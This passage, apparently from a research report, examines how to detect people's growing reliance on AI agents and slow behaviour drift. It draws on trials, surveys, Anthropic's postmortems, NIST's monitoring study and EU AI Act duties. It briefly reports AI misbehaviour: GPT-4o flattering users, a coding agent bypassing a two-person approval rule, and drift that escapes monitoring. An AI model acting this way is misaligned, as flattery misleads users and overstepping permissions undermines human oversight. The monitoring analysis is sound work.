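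Participants could still choose which tasks to submit. Dubach reports that 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable only for tasks that enter the trial, and the withheld tasks are probably those where AI helps most.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. A team has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, an average saving of 23%. If developers keep 30 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 70 is about 11%. Even with perfect random assignment of those 70 tasks, the trial's estimate would be about half the true benefit.

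METR likewise thinks the follow-up's figures probably understate how much AI sped up developers in early 2026. It is changing the study's design and looking for other ways to measure the effect. Asking developers how much time they save would avoid the problem of refusal, but METR found in its first trial that such estimates can be quite wrong.

Refusals would distort a study of reliance in the same way, although METR measured time rather than checking. People who have stopped practising a skill may be the least willing to show how they work without the agent. If they refuse, a withdrawal test would find little loss of skill because the remaining participants would be those who depend on the agent least. This distortion could get worse as people rely on the agent more.

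Evaluators can calculate how much refusals could affect the result of a withdrawal test. If 70% of staff agree to the test and 20% of those fail a task without the agent, then 14% of all staff failed. The 30% who refused might all have passed or all have failed if tested, so the failure rate for all staff lies between 14% and 44%. Some staff may refuse only because working without the agent would be slow and tedious, so a refusal doesn't prove lost skill.

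Participants who agree to work without the agent may also secretly use another one. This shrinks the measured difference, as happens in an A/B test when habits spread between colleagues.

The simplest remedy is to start early, with random start dates or a holdback group, before people have built their habits around the agent. For a product that everyone already uses, researchers can randomise an invitation instead of access. For example, a company might invite a random half of its programmers to try auto-approve. If 60% of the invited programmers use it, compared with 30% of the others, the invitation has changed the behaviour of 30%. If the invited group also has 3 more undetected errors per 1,000 actions, the effect on the people who changed is

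3 / 0.30 = 10 more errors per 1,000 actions.

This calculation assumes that the invitation affects errors only by changing whether people use auto-approve, and that it discourages nobody from using auto-approve. The result applies only to people whose behaviour the invitation can change, not to those who would use auto-approve regardless.

Planted errors avoid the refusal problem because everyone keeps the agent. A company can plant comparable errors for new and experienced users, or for randomly chosen groups with different approval settings, and compare how often each group catches the errors and how often it flags correct work. This would show whether people still catch the agent's mistakes, but not how well they could do the work alone.

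## Surveys, interviews and complaints

A planted error can show that a user missed a mistake, but not why they had stopped checking. Asking them can reveal whether they were in a hurry, thought the agent was reliable, or assumed that a colleague would check. Users can also report whether they feel able to do without the agent and which checks they have dropped, including those that no log would have recorded, such as looking up a hotel's address on a map.

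Self-reports miss errors that people never noticed, and people can misjudge effects they have experienced, as developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. Someone who has gradually cut down on checking may not remember how much they used to check, and an employee may claim to check everything because the employer requires it. Questions about a specific recent action, such as "Did you open the itinerary before the agent paid for it?", are easier to answer accurately. A team can also compare some of the answers with its logs.

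### Why people keep using assistants that make mistakes

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users of chat assistants in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. "Agency" here means a person's ability to shape the world around them, not AI agents. Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. In each country, a friend or relative joined each of four participants for another hour, so the researchers could compare users' accounts of their habits with what someone close to them had seen.

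Participants most often reported that regular use had made them more capable. They said they got tasks done faster, thought more clearly, understood their feelings better and handled other people with more confidence. Fewer felt better able to deal with institutions.

Among people who reported such gains, even serious errors rarely changed how much they used AI. A business owner whom the study calls Rhonda asked a chatbot to create a presentation for investors. It repeatedly replied that the work was nearly finished, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her leave a religious cult.

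Beacock and colleagues argue that these results challenge two common assumptions: that people will keep using a machine only if it is reliable, and that trust grows with each success and shrinks with each failure. A medical student who had received a false figure in investment advice told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." In their account, users weigh what they gain against the harm an error might do them.

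The researchers recruited people who used AI every day, which weakens this argument because the study excluded anyone who had quit after a serious mistake. If 40 of 100 people quit after such a mistake, interviews with the other 60 would suggest that mistakes don't put people off.

The study also explains continued use better than it explains reliance. Someone can use a chatbot daily and still check every answer, and trust may affect how closely they check. Lee and See held that trust guides reliance without determining it, so the interviews are stronger evidence against a model in which trust alone determines reliance than against theirs.

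Users can be right that an agent helps them and still rely on it more than is warranted. Suppose an agent drafts 20 letters a week for a solicitor and saves her 15 minutes on each, or five hours in total. On average, one of the 20 contains an error that takes two hours to fix once the letter has been sent. If she sends every letter unread, she still saves three hours a week on average. But if a two-minute check catches 80% of errors, she would save almost four hours by checking every letter. She may even believe she is saving the full five hours, because the errors come to light weeks later and she doesn't connect them with the agent.

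Many participants worried about overreliance. One man who used AI for data analysis described having to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. A woman who enjoyed longer lunches thanks to AI feared that it might become too convenient. Like most of the others, they did not plan to change their habits. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with the loss of skills that people will need later.

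People whose lives were unpredictable tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains. One woman with several jobs and little support described her chatbot as an adviser and a "big sister". People with little confidence in their own judgement tended to defer to the chatbot and to blame themselves when it failed. They might be the least likely to notice or report an error, although the study is too small to do more than suggest this. Google funded the study, which took place before AI agents were widespread, and the participants were recruited as early adopters.

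### Whether people feel able to stop

Not checking an assistant's answers and being unable to go a day without it can each occur without the other, so *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) distinguishes reliance from problematic use, which it defines as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life.

The participants were US adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment with chat assistants in 2024. When it ended in August, they answered three questions, each scored from 1 to 4, about each of four motives for using AI: escape from problems, company, entertainment, and practical purposes such as learning. A year later, 114 of the 149 people who had completed the experiment answered ten questions about problematic use, including preoccupation with AI and interference with work and sleep. The researchers averaged these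 answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

Problematic use was uncommon. The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of 3. But stronger motives in 2024 predicted higher scores in 2025, after adjusting for age, education and mental health.

| Motive in August 2024 | Increase in the 2025 score per standard deviation of motive |
|---|---|
| Company | 0.33 points |
| Escape | 0.31 points |
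| Entertainment | 0.29 points |
| Practical purposes | 0.20 points |
| All four combined | 0.37 points |

The combined figure is about half a standard deviation of the problematic-use score, a moderate effect. The differences between the four motives were not statistically significant.

Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the link between overall motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency of use. The researchers warn that these percentages are unstable because the sample is so small. The questions about emotional use and problematic use may also overlap, because the scale of problematic use covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. People who use AI to manage their feelings would then tend to score higher on both. Because the researchers measured emotional use only in 2025, the study can't show whether it came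 before problematic use or whether anyone's use became more emotional over the year.

They also didn't measure problematic use in 2024, so people with strong motives may already have had trouble stopping. They left out two questions from the original scale, about irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar ground. Those questions bear most directly on whether someone can stop, so the score measures this only indirectly. People who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so the study may have lost some of those most at risk.

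The original experiment had asked some participants to use an assistant for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. A year later, their problematic-use scores did not differ significantly from those of participants who had used AI as usual. But the groups had 69 and 45 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation.

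Suh and colleagues suggest that developers ask users what they want from AI, because logs may not reveal motives. A developer could ask a random group of new users the same short questions when they join and again every few months. The answers would show whether people who came for practical help had started to use the product for comfort. The one-year study could not show this.

### How use can rise while trust falls

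Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey that asks about AI tools. The 2025 edition drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries (ADTmag, 2026). The table shows the survey's figures on use (Stack Overflow, 2025), trust (Rowe, 2025) and distrust (Shein, 2025).

| Share of respondents who | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
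| Trust the accuracy of AI tools | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

Use can rise while trust falls because a tool can be worth using even if it is often wrong. Suppose a programming task takes an hour by hand. An AI tool drafts the code in 5 minutes, and a check that catches every error takes 15. If the draft is wrong, the programmer starts again by hand. With half the drafts wrong, the average time is

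5 + 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes,

which is still ten minutes faster than working without the tool. Here, the tool saves time as long as fewer than two-thirds of its drafts are wrong. A programmer who distrusts it and uses it every day is being perfectly consistent.

Experience may also teach people where the tools fail. Rowe reads the figures this way, and ADTmag reports complaints about output that looks plausible and runs but still wastes time. However, the survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, and a smaller survey gives some evidence against this reading. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), lack of trust was a barrier to learning with AI for 47% of weekly users but only 38% of daily users. Experience may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more.

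A change in who uses AI could produce the same trend. Suppose 60 of 100 developers use AI and 30 of them trust it. Then 20 sceptics start using it because their employers expect them to. Use rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of users who trust it falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Some developers feel pressure to use AI. In Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), one engineer says AI makes his work less fulfilling but fears falling behind without it. He says the pressure comes from the industry, not his manager.

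The 2026 Stack Overflow survey, published in October, is hard to compare with earlier years. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it for important decisions. These figures don't show whether trust rose or fell, because the earlier question was about accuracy in general. Stack Overflow also changed its question about use in both 2025 and 2026, according to Our World in Data. In 2025, 78.5% of respondents used AI tools at least occasionally. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% said they used none in 2026, which would leave about 83% using them. The rise is small enough that the new wording could account for it.

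All these surveys rely on volunteers, many of them recruited by Stack Overflow through its own site and mailing list. Libnanews notes that only 17,464 of the 30,903 respondents in 2026 answered the question about coding assistants and agents.

Measuring how much people trust an AI also doesn't show how often they check its work. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese account of the results, reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's record).

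The wording accounts for part of this apparently large gap between belief and behaviour. A developer who checks everything except spelling corrections doesn't "always" check, and one who expects a single error in 1,000 changes doesn't "fully" trust the tool. Many of the unchecked changes may also be harmless, since 88% of the developers used AI for prototypes. But 58% used it for critical services, where skipping a check is much harder to justify. The published figures don't show which changes went unchecked. Asking developers about their last change to a critical service would help distinguish warranted reliance from overreliance.

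### What Claude's users noticed in 2025

With complaints, unlike surveys, users decide what to report and when, so complaints are useful for detecting behaviour drift that nobody thought to ask about.

In early August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. The other two began on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.

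On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first fault far more common. In the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

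Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began, because the early reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Suppose, for example, that users complain about one normal answer in 1,000 and one faulty answer in 100. Without the fault, 100,000 requests produce 100 complaints. If 0.8% of the answers are faulty, the total rises to about 107, which a busy support team would probably not notice. If 16% are faulty, it rises to 244.

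The company's tests did not detect the decline. Before releasing a change, its engineers run benchmarks and spot checks and try the change on a small group of users. The evaluations were noisy, and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, a test that scores only the final result may miss it. Symptoms also varied across platforms, which made the problem look random.

Privacy rules made diagnosis harder because they limit when Anthropic's engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore lacked some of the examples they needed to reproduce the faults, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this delayed diagnosis. A complaint sent through the product is particularly useful under such rules because it alerts engineers to a problem and gives them an example they can examine.

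Anthropic began to reverse the changes behind the second and third faults on 2 and 4 September. It deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after that fault began, but did not finish rolling it out on its own platform until about 16 September. User complaints about an older model, Claude Opus 3, also helped to find part of the problem and led Anthropic to reverse one of the changes on that model too.

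### A second decline, in Claude Code

The next round of complaints, in March and April 2026, was about the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the product around the model.

| What changed | What users noticed | What tests before release showed | Days until Anthropic reversed or fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: the default reasoning effort went from high to medium | The agent seemed less intelligent | Slightly worse results with much less delay | 34 |
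| 26 March: after an idle hour, a bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | No problem | 15 |
| 16 April: a new instruction limited the length of replies | Anthropic lists no separate symptom | No decline | 4 |

Anthropic's tests did show that the first change reduced quality, but the company judged the loss acceptable in exchange for speed. Complaints showed that users disagreed. The company added notices about how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, so only Anthropic could fix the problem for most users.

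Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug that deleted reasoning. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Confirming the cause took more than a week. Internal use offers little protection if staff use a different version from customers, and Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version.

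Weeks of testing had also found nothing wrong with the instruction to keep replies short. Anthropic discovered the instruction's effect only because the complaints prompted a wider investigation, in which one broader test showed a 3% drop. The company now plans to run more tests on each change of instructions and to release more gradually any change that might reduce quality.

Users' reports seemed contradictory because the three changes affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied widely depending on when people used the agent and which features they used. Anthropic began investigating in early March, before it had made two of the three changes. The April report doesn't mention privacy rules as a cause of delay.

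Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. The number of complaints is less informative, because once word of a decline spreads, people may blame it for ordinary mistakes they would previously have ignored. Users can also correctly notice a change but misidentify its cause. In both reports, Anthropic denies deliberately making its models worse, but outsiders can't fully check its account. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers had cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses, and that one user doubted whether Anthropic had found every fault.

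### Changes that people enjoy

All six problems in Anthropic's two reports made Claude worse in ways that users could dislike. A change that pleases users is much less likely to produce complaints, because a user has to notice a problem, object to it and report it.

If an update makes an agent ask fewer questions before it acts, users will probably welcome the fewer interruptions. But if the agent now sometimes books a ticket without saying that it is non-refundable, they will complain only after they try to cancel one. Flattery can go unreported for longer because users may never find out that an honest answer would have been different.

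Changes that make a model more pleasing can still irritate users if they go far enough. The April 2025 GPT-4o update flattered users so blatantly that OpenAI found the problem within days from early use and feedback. Users later complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A smaller increase in agreeableness might have drawn no complaints.

Complaints also become less informative as users rely more on an agent, because they notice fewer of its errors. If an agent makes 100 errors, and users notice 60% of them and report a tenth of those, the developer receives 6 complaints. If the agent later makes 200 errors but users notice only 30%, the developer still receives 6 complaints, although the number of unnoticed errors has risen from 40 to 140.

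A team can partly correct for this by questioning a random sample of users, including satisfied ones, and having experts review some of those users' completed tasks. An unexplained rise in satisfaction after an update deserves the same scrutiny as a fall.

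## What developers, deployers and regulators can each see

No single organisation holds all the records needed to review a random sample of an agent's work. Suppose a company uses an agent to buy office supplies. A software firm sells the agent, which runs on another developer's model. The agent proposes 400 orders a month, and staff approve each one. Between January and December, one supplier's share of the orders rises by two percentage points a month, from 30% to 52%, while the average time staff take to approve an order falls from 40 seconds to 20. That supplier charges 6% more than its rivals for the same goods.

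| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of model updates and test results for each version | Model developer | How one company's orders change over a year |
| The agent's instructions, tools and past actions | Software firm | Whether the goods were good value |
| Orders, prices paid and deliveries | The company | Whether the model changed |
| Time of each approval and who gave it | The company or the software firm | Whether anyone read the order |
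| Reports of harm | Regulators and public databases | Problems that nobody reported |

The company could detect the shift from its invoices alone. With 400 orders a month, the share has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a two-point rise from one month to the next could easily be chance. By May the share is 38%, and the difference from January is statistically significant if the orders are independent. But the invoices don't show the cause. The supplier may have improved its deliveries, staff may be ordering different things, or the developer may have updated the model.

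The developer has many customers, so it could check whether the same change in behaviour occurred at hundreds of companies after an update. However, it often sees only individual requests, as Anthropic did when it studied agents built on its API. The change may also not show up in the developer's totals. Suppose the model has started to favour whichever supplier comes first in a list. If 1,000 companies each list a different supplier first, no supplier's overall share changes much. The developer would notice only if it recorded each supplier's position in the list as well as its name.

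If the company recorded the model version with every order, it could compare the supplier's share before and after each update without access to the developer's other records.

### NIST's study of monitoring problems

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes similar divisions across the industry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from universities and industry. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others that those papers cited or participants suggested, then sorted comments and excerpts into six categories of monitoring.

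| Category | What it could mean for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still choose suitable goods at fair prices? |
| Operational | Do orders go through without delays or outages? |
| Human factors | Do staff understand and check what they approve? |
| Security | Can a supplier manipulate it through a product listing? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law and the company's rules? |
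| Large-scale impacts | What happens to small suppliers if thousands of companies use it? |

The agent's shift to one supplier is a functionality issue, while the staff's faster approvals are a human factors issue. If different teams monitor the two, each may see a small change that looks harmless. The purchasing team might assume that staff still check every order, and the approvals team might assume that the agent still chooses well.

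Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and participants raised a wider range of problems about them. Rao and colleagues suggest that monitoring human factors may be relatively underexplored. One gap is research on feedback loops between people and AI systems. In the example, staff who approve orders faster probably reject fewer of them. If the software firm uses rejections to correct the agent, it has fewer of them to learn from, and the agent's preference for one supplier may grow.

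Participants also asked how to detect drift when a team keeps intervening. If the software firm adjusts the agent's instructions whenever the supplier's share passes 35%, the share would stay fairly stable even if each new model had a stronger preference for that supplier. The drift would appear only in the growing number of adjustments.

Drift is harder to measure when baselines are missing, when correct answers arrive late or not at all, and when logs are fragmented. To find out whether staff approve expensive orders too quickly after an update, a company has to match its invoices with approval times and model versions, which may be stored in different systems. If it can match 90% of orders to an approval time and 80% of those to a model version, it has complete records for only 72% of orders. The missing orders may differ from the rest, for example if they come from one office with older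 software.

The parties sometimes have reasons not to share records, even when they could. Activity logs may contain personal data, and a developer may have promised business customers not to share their information. Workshop participants saw few incentives to report incidents. Some use is also hidden from the company itself, which can't monitor what employees do with AI through personal accounts.

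The study gathers experts' views and published research, so it can't show how often monitoring fails. It quotes participants anonymously, which makes it hard to tell whether a complaint came from a developer or a deployer. It doesn't set a standard, and it reports the lack of trusted guidelines as a gap. NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, lists open questions, including how often to monitor and how to reduce the burden on customers.

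### The EU's duties on high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these parties to monitor AI systems and pass on information, but the duties discussed here apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses such as employment, education and credit scoring. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list, so the office-supplies agent would probably not be covered.

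Suppose the company also uses the agent to hire temporary workers through several staffing agencies, and the agent slowly shifts towards one of them. Because the agent now selects people for jobs, it would probably count as high-risk under the Act. The software firm is the "provider", which the Act defines as the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The company is the deployer.

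*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. This does not require anyone to measure overreliance, so a warning on the approval screen might help to meet the requirement even if staff soon stopped reading it.

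The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company must monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider where relevant. If it has reason to think using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

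The company must also keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, unless data protection or other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for slow drift. At the end of December, a company that deletes older logs could see that the favoured agency's share had risen from 42% in July to 52%, but not that it had earlier risen from 30%. Invoices might still show the older shares, but probably not the approval times. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that mid-sized companies often can't show that their retention policies cover particular AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

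Providers have a separate duty to monitor their products after sale. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, in proportion to its risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources and must allow the provider to assess whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. The article does not list the measures to collect, so one provider might track rejection rates and approval times while another might record only accuracy and outages.

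The Commission must publish guidance, including a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027. If the template includes reliance, many providers will probably measure it. They would have three months to prepare before the duties begin for uses such as hiring.

### The postponed dates

The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

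It is less clear when the duty to report serious incidents starts. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the postponed dates for deployers' duties, but *Article 73* on the same site still gives 2 August 2026 for incident reports. The *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank, notes that the Omnibus left the general start date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. Even if the reporting duty formally applies already, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems start later. It may therefore have little practical effect before December 2027.

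### Whether gradual overreliance triggers a duty

Overreliance alone would almost certainly not require an incident report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
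- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Staff who approve workers in 20 seconds instead of 40 have not caused any of these. Nor does the office-supplies agent's overspending resemble serious harm to property. If an average order is worth £250 at the rivals' prices, the extra 88 orders a month going to the expensive supplier by December raise the company's bill by

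88 × £250 × 6% = £1,320 a month.

That may matter to the company, but the draft describes serious property harm mainly as damage that makes something unusable.

The answer could change if overreliance allowed serious harm to happen. The draft counts indirect causes, such as an AI system's wrong analysis of a scan that leads a doctor to make a harmful treatment decision, so human approval does not by itself remove the duty to report. But the draft excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider might argue that a deployer's staff made such an error by approving orders without reading them. Against this, Article 14 explicitly mentions the risk of automation bias, so providers can hardly call it unexpected. The draft does not settle whether the exclusion would apply.

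In the staffing example, a preference for one agency is not in itself discrimination, but if the agent began to exclude workers because of their ethnicity or gender, that would resemble one of the draft's examples of a reportable breach. The draft limits such reports to significant, large-scale interference with fundamental rights, so a problem at one small company might not qualify.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These limits suit sudden events. When an agent's behaviour shifts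 slowly, the deployer and the provider may never become aware that it is excluding people, because each choice looks reasonable on its own.

The monitoring duties are more likely to cover gradual overreliance. The company has to track how often staff reject a worker the agent proposes if the software firm's instructions say so, but its duty is less clear if they don't mention rejections. DLA Piper, a law firm, recommends recording and analysing every override and using patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the system.

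The EU AI Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on reporting serious incidents. The European Commission published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September 2025 and took public comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

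Regulators can also ask for information that nobody has reported. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026. Some of the requests were about how providers monitor their models after release. If the information it receives is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

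These requests may reveal a developer's monitoring methods, but not how quickly one company's staff approve orders. The AI Office oversees the model's developer, while a national authority would normally oversee an agent that another firm built on that model. An investigator who suspected that a model update had changed a company's hiring might therefore need records from the model's developer, the firm that built the agent and the company itself.

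### Monitoring and privacy

Approval times might reveal overreliance, but they also show how each employee works, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that recording them is workplace surveillance. Article 26 offers some protection by requiring employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Where data protection law requires an impact assessment, the employer must also draw on the provider's information about the system. But telling workers about a system doesn't mean they have consented to it, and the article doesn't specify what an employer may measure about approvals.

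Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose monitoring only aggregate patterns over time, without profiling users or following individuals across sessions. Software would turn details such as output volume and repeated structures into summary signals. People would interpret unusual changes, and the system would not impose automatic penalties. The proposal is conceptual, and they do not test whether these signals detect dependence.

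Aggregation also makes it harder to tell whether people are checking less or the mix of people has changed. Suppose careful employees take 60 seconds to approve an order and their faster colleagues take 10. If the careful group's share of orders dropped from 60% to 20%, the purchasing company's average would fall from 40 seconds to 20, even though neither group had sped up. To distinguish this from a general decline in checking, the company would need to group approvals by person or by some stable characteristic, such as team.

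Replacing each employee's name with a code would let analysts follow the same person over time. But according to research cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and activity details can identify users even without names. If only one buyer works on Saturdays, for example, a manager could easily recognise that person's approvals. An outside analyst could hold the codes and give managers only team results, but this would cost more. Reporting results only for groups that meet a minimum size, as Clio does, would protect people further but could hide a small purchasing team altogether.

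Deleting logs early protects staff but removes the baseline needed to detect slow change. The company could delete the individual records but keep monthly summaries, such as the average approval time for small and large orders. These would preserve the trend, but analysts couldn't use them to answer questions nobody had anticipated, such as whether staff checked orders less carefully after lunch.

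The company could also examine the agent's choices instead of the staff's behaviour. Each month, a buyer could get rival quotes for 50 randomly chosen orders that staff had approved. This check would need little personal data and could reveal the 6% overcharge. It would take more work than reading a dashboard, and it wouldn't show why staff had missed the problem. The company might then measure approval times for a limited period, after agreeing with staff that managers won't use them in appraisals.

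Developers face a similar trade-off with their customers' data, since privacy-preserving classification can hide rare behaviour. A software firm could ask each company to calculate each supplier's share of its purchases and report only how much the shares changed, without names or prices. If shares moved sharply at many companies after the same update, the firm would have good reason to investigate. This method would still depend on companies agreeing to take part and calculating the shares in the same way.

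### What incident databases can add

Researchers outside these organisations often rely on public databases of AI incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used two of these databases to classify failures between people and agents. They began with 3,754 records and searched for product names, tags and words in titles. After removing duplicates and checking the rest against news reports, they had 695 incidents. Their broad definition of an agent includes many chatbots.

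The team sorted these incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to several. Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents and generally agreed. The search missed some relevant cases. The team checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not selected, and found 23 that belonged in the study. That rate suggests about 230 incidents are missing overall, so the study probably includes about three-quarters of the relevant ones. All 23 fitted the existing types, which suggests the classification covers the databases' contents fairly well.

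Three of the types develop over time:

| Type of failure | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | Over three weeks, people talked a Claude vending agent into giveaways and zero prices until the venture went broke |
| Permissions extend beyond their original purpose | Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a two-person approval rule |
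| Users become emotionally or mentally dependent | After months of routine Autopilot use, a Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of a fatal 37-minute trip |

These cases give investigators concrete patterns to look for and show that the consequences depend on how an organisation sets up an agent as well as on its model. Wang and colleagues found all 12 types both where users took part in each step and where the agent led the work, but more autonomous agents could do more before anyone intervened. In the purchasing example, capping the agent's spending with one supplier could contain the drift even if the model's preference stayed the same.

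The databases can't show how common slow drift is. Wang and colleagues stress that their counts describe reported failures, not failures in actual use. Suppose agents delete important files in 1,000 cases and gradually come to favour a worse supplier in 50,000. If people report one deletion in 100 and one case of drift in 10,000, a database will contain 10 deletions and 5 cases of drift, so deletions will look twice as common even though drift happens 50 times as often.

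The vending agent, the bypassed approval rule and the fatal trip all had outcomes that were easy to notice. The purchasing company sees only a somewhat higher bill, which it may attribute to inflation. Wang and colleagues excluded cases without an actual failure or harm, so they would leave out a change in supplier that had not yet caused any harm. This exclusion makes sense for a study of failures, but it removes the early cases that would be most useful for detecting drift.

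Even when someone reports a case, the record may lack the information needed to explain it. Incident reports rarely describe an agent's approval requirements or background work consistently, so Wang and colleagues could code autonomy only as low or high. For example, they could not compare companies that approve every order with companies that approve only large ones.

Regular reports of trends would be more useful than a larger collection of incidents. A company could report each supplier's share, rejection rates and model versions every quarter, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Researchers could then compare companies before and after an update. But these figures might reveal commercial secrets, and companies that monitor their agents well would appear to have more problems than those that don't monitor them.
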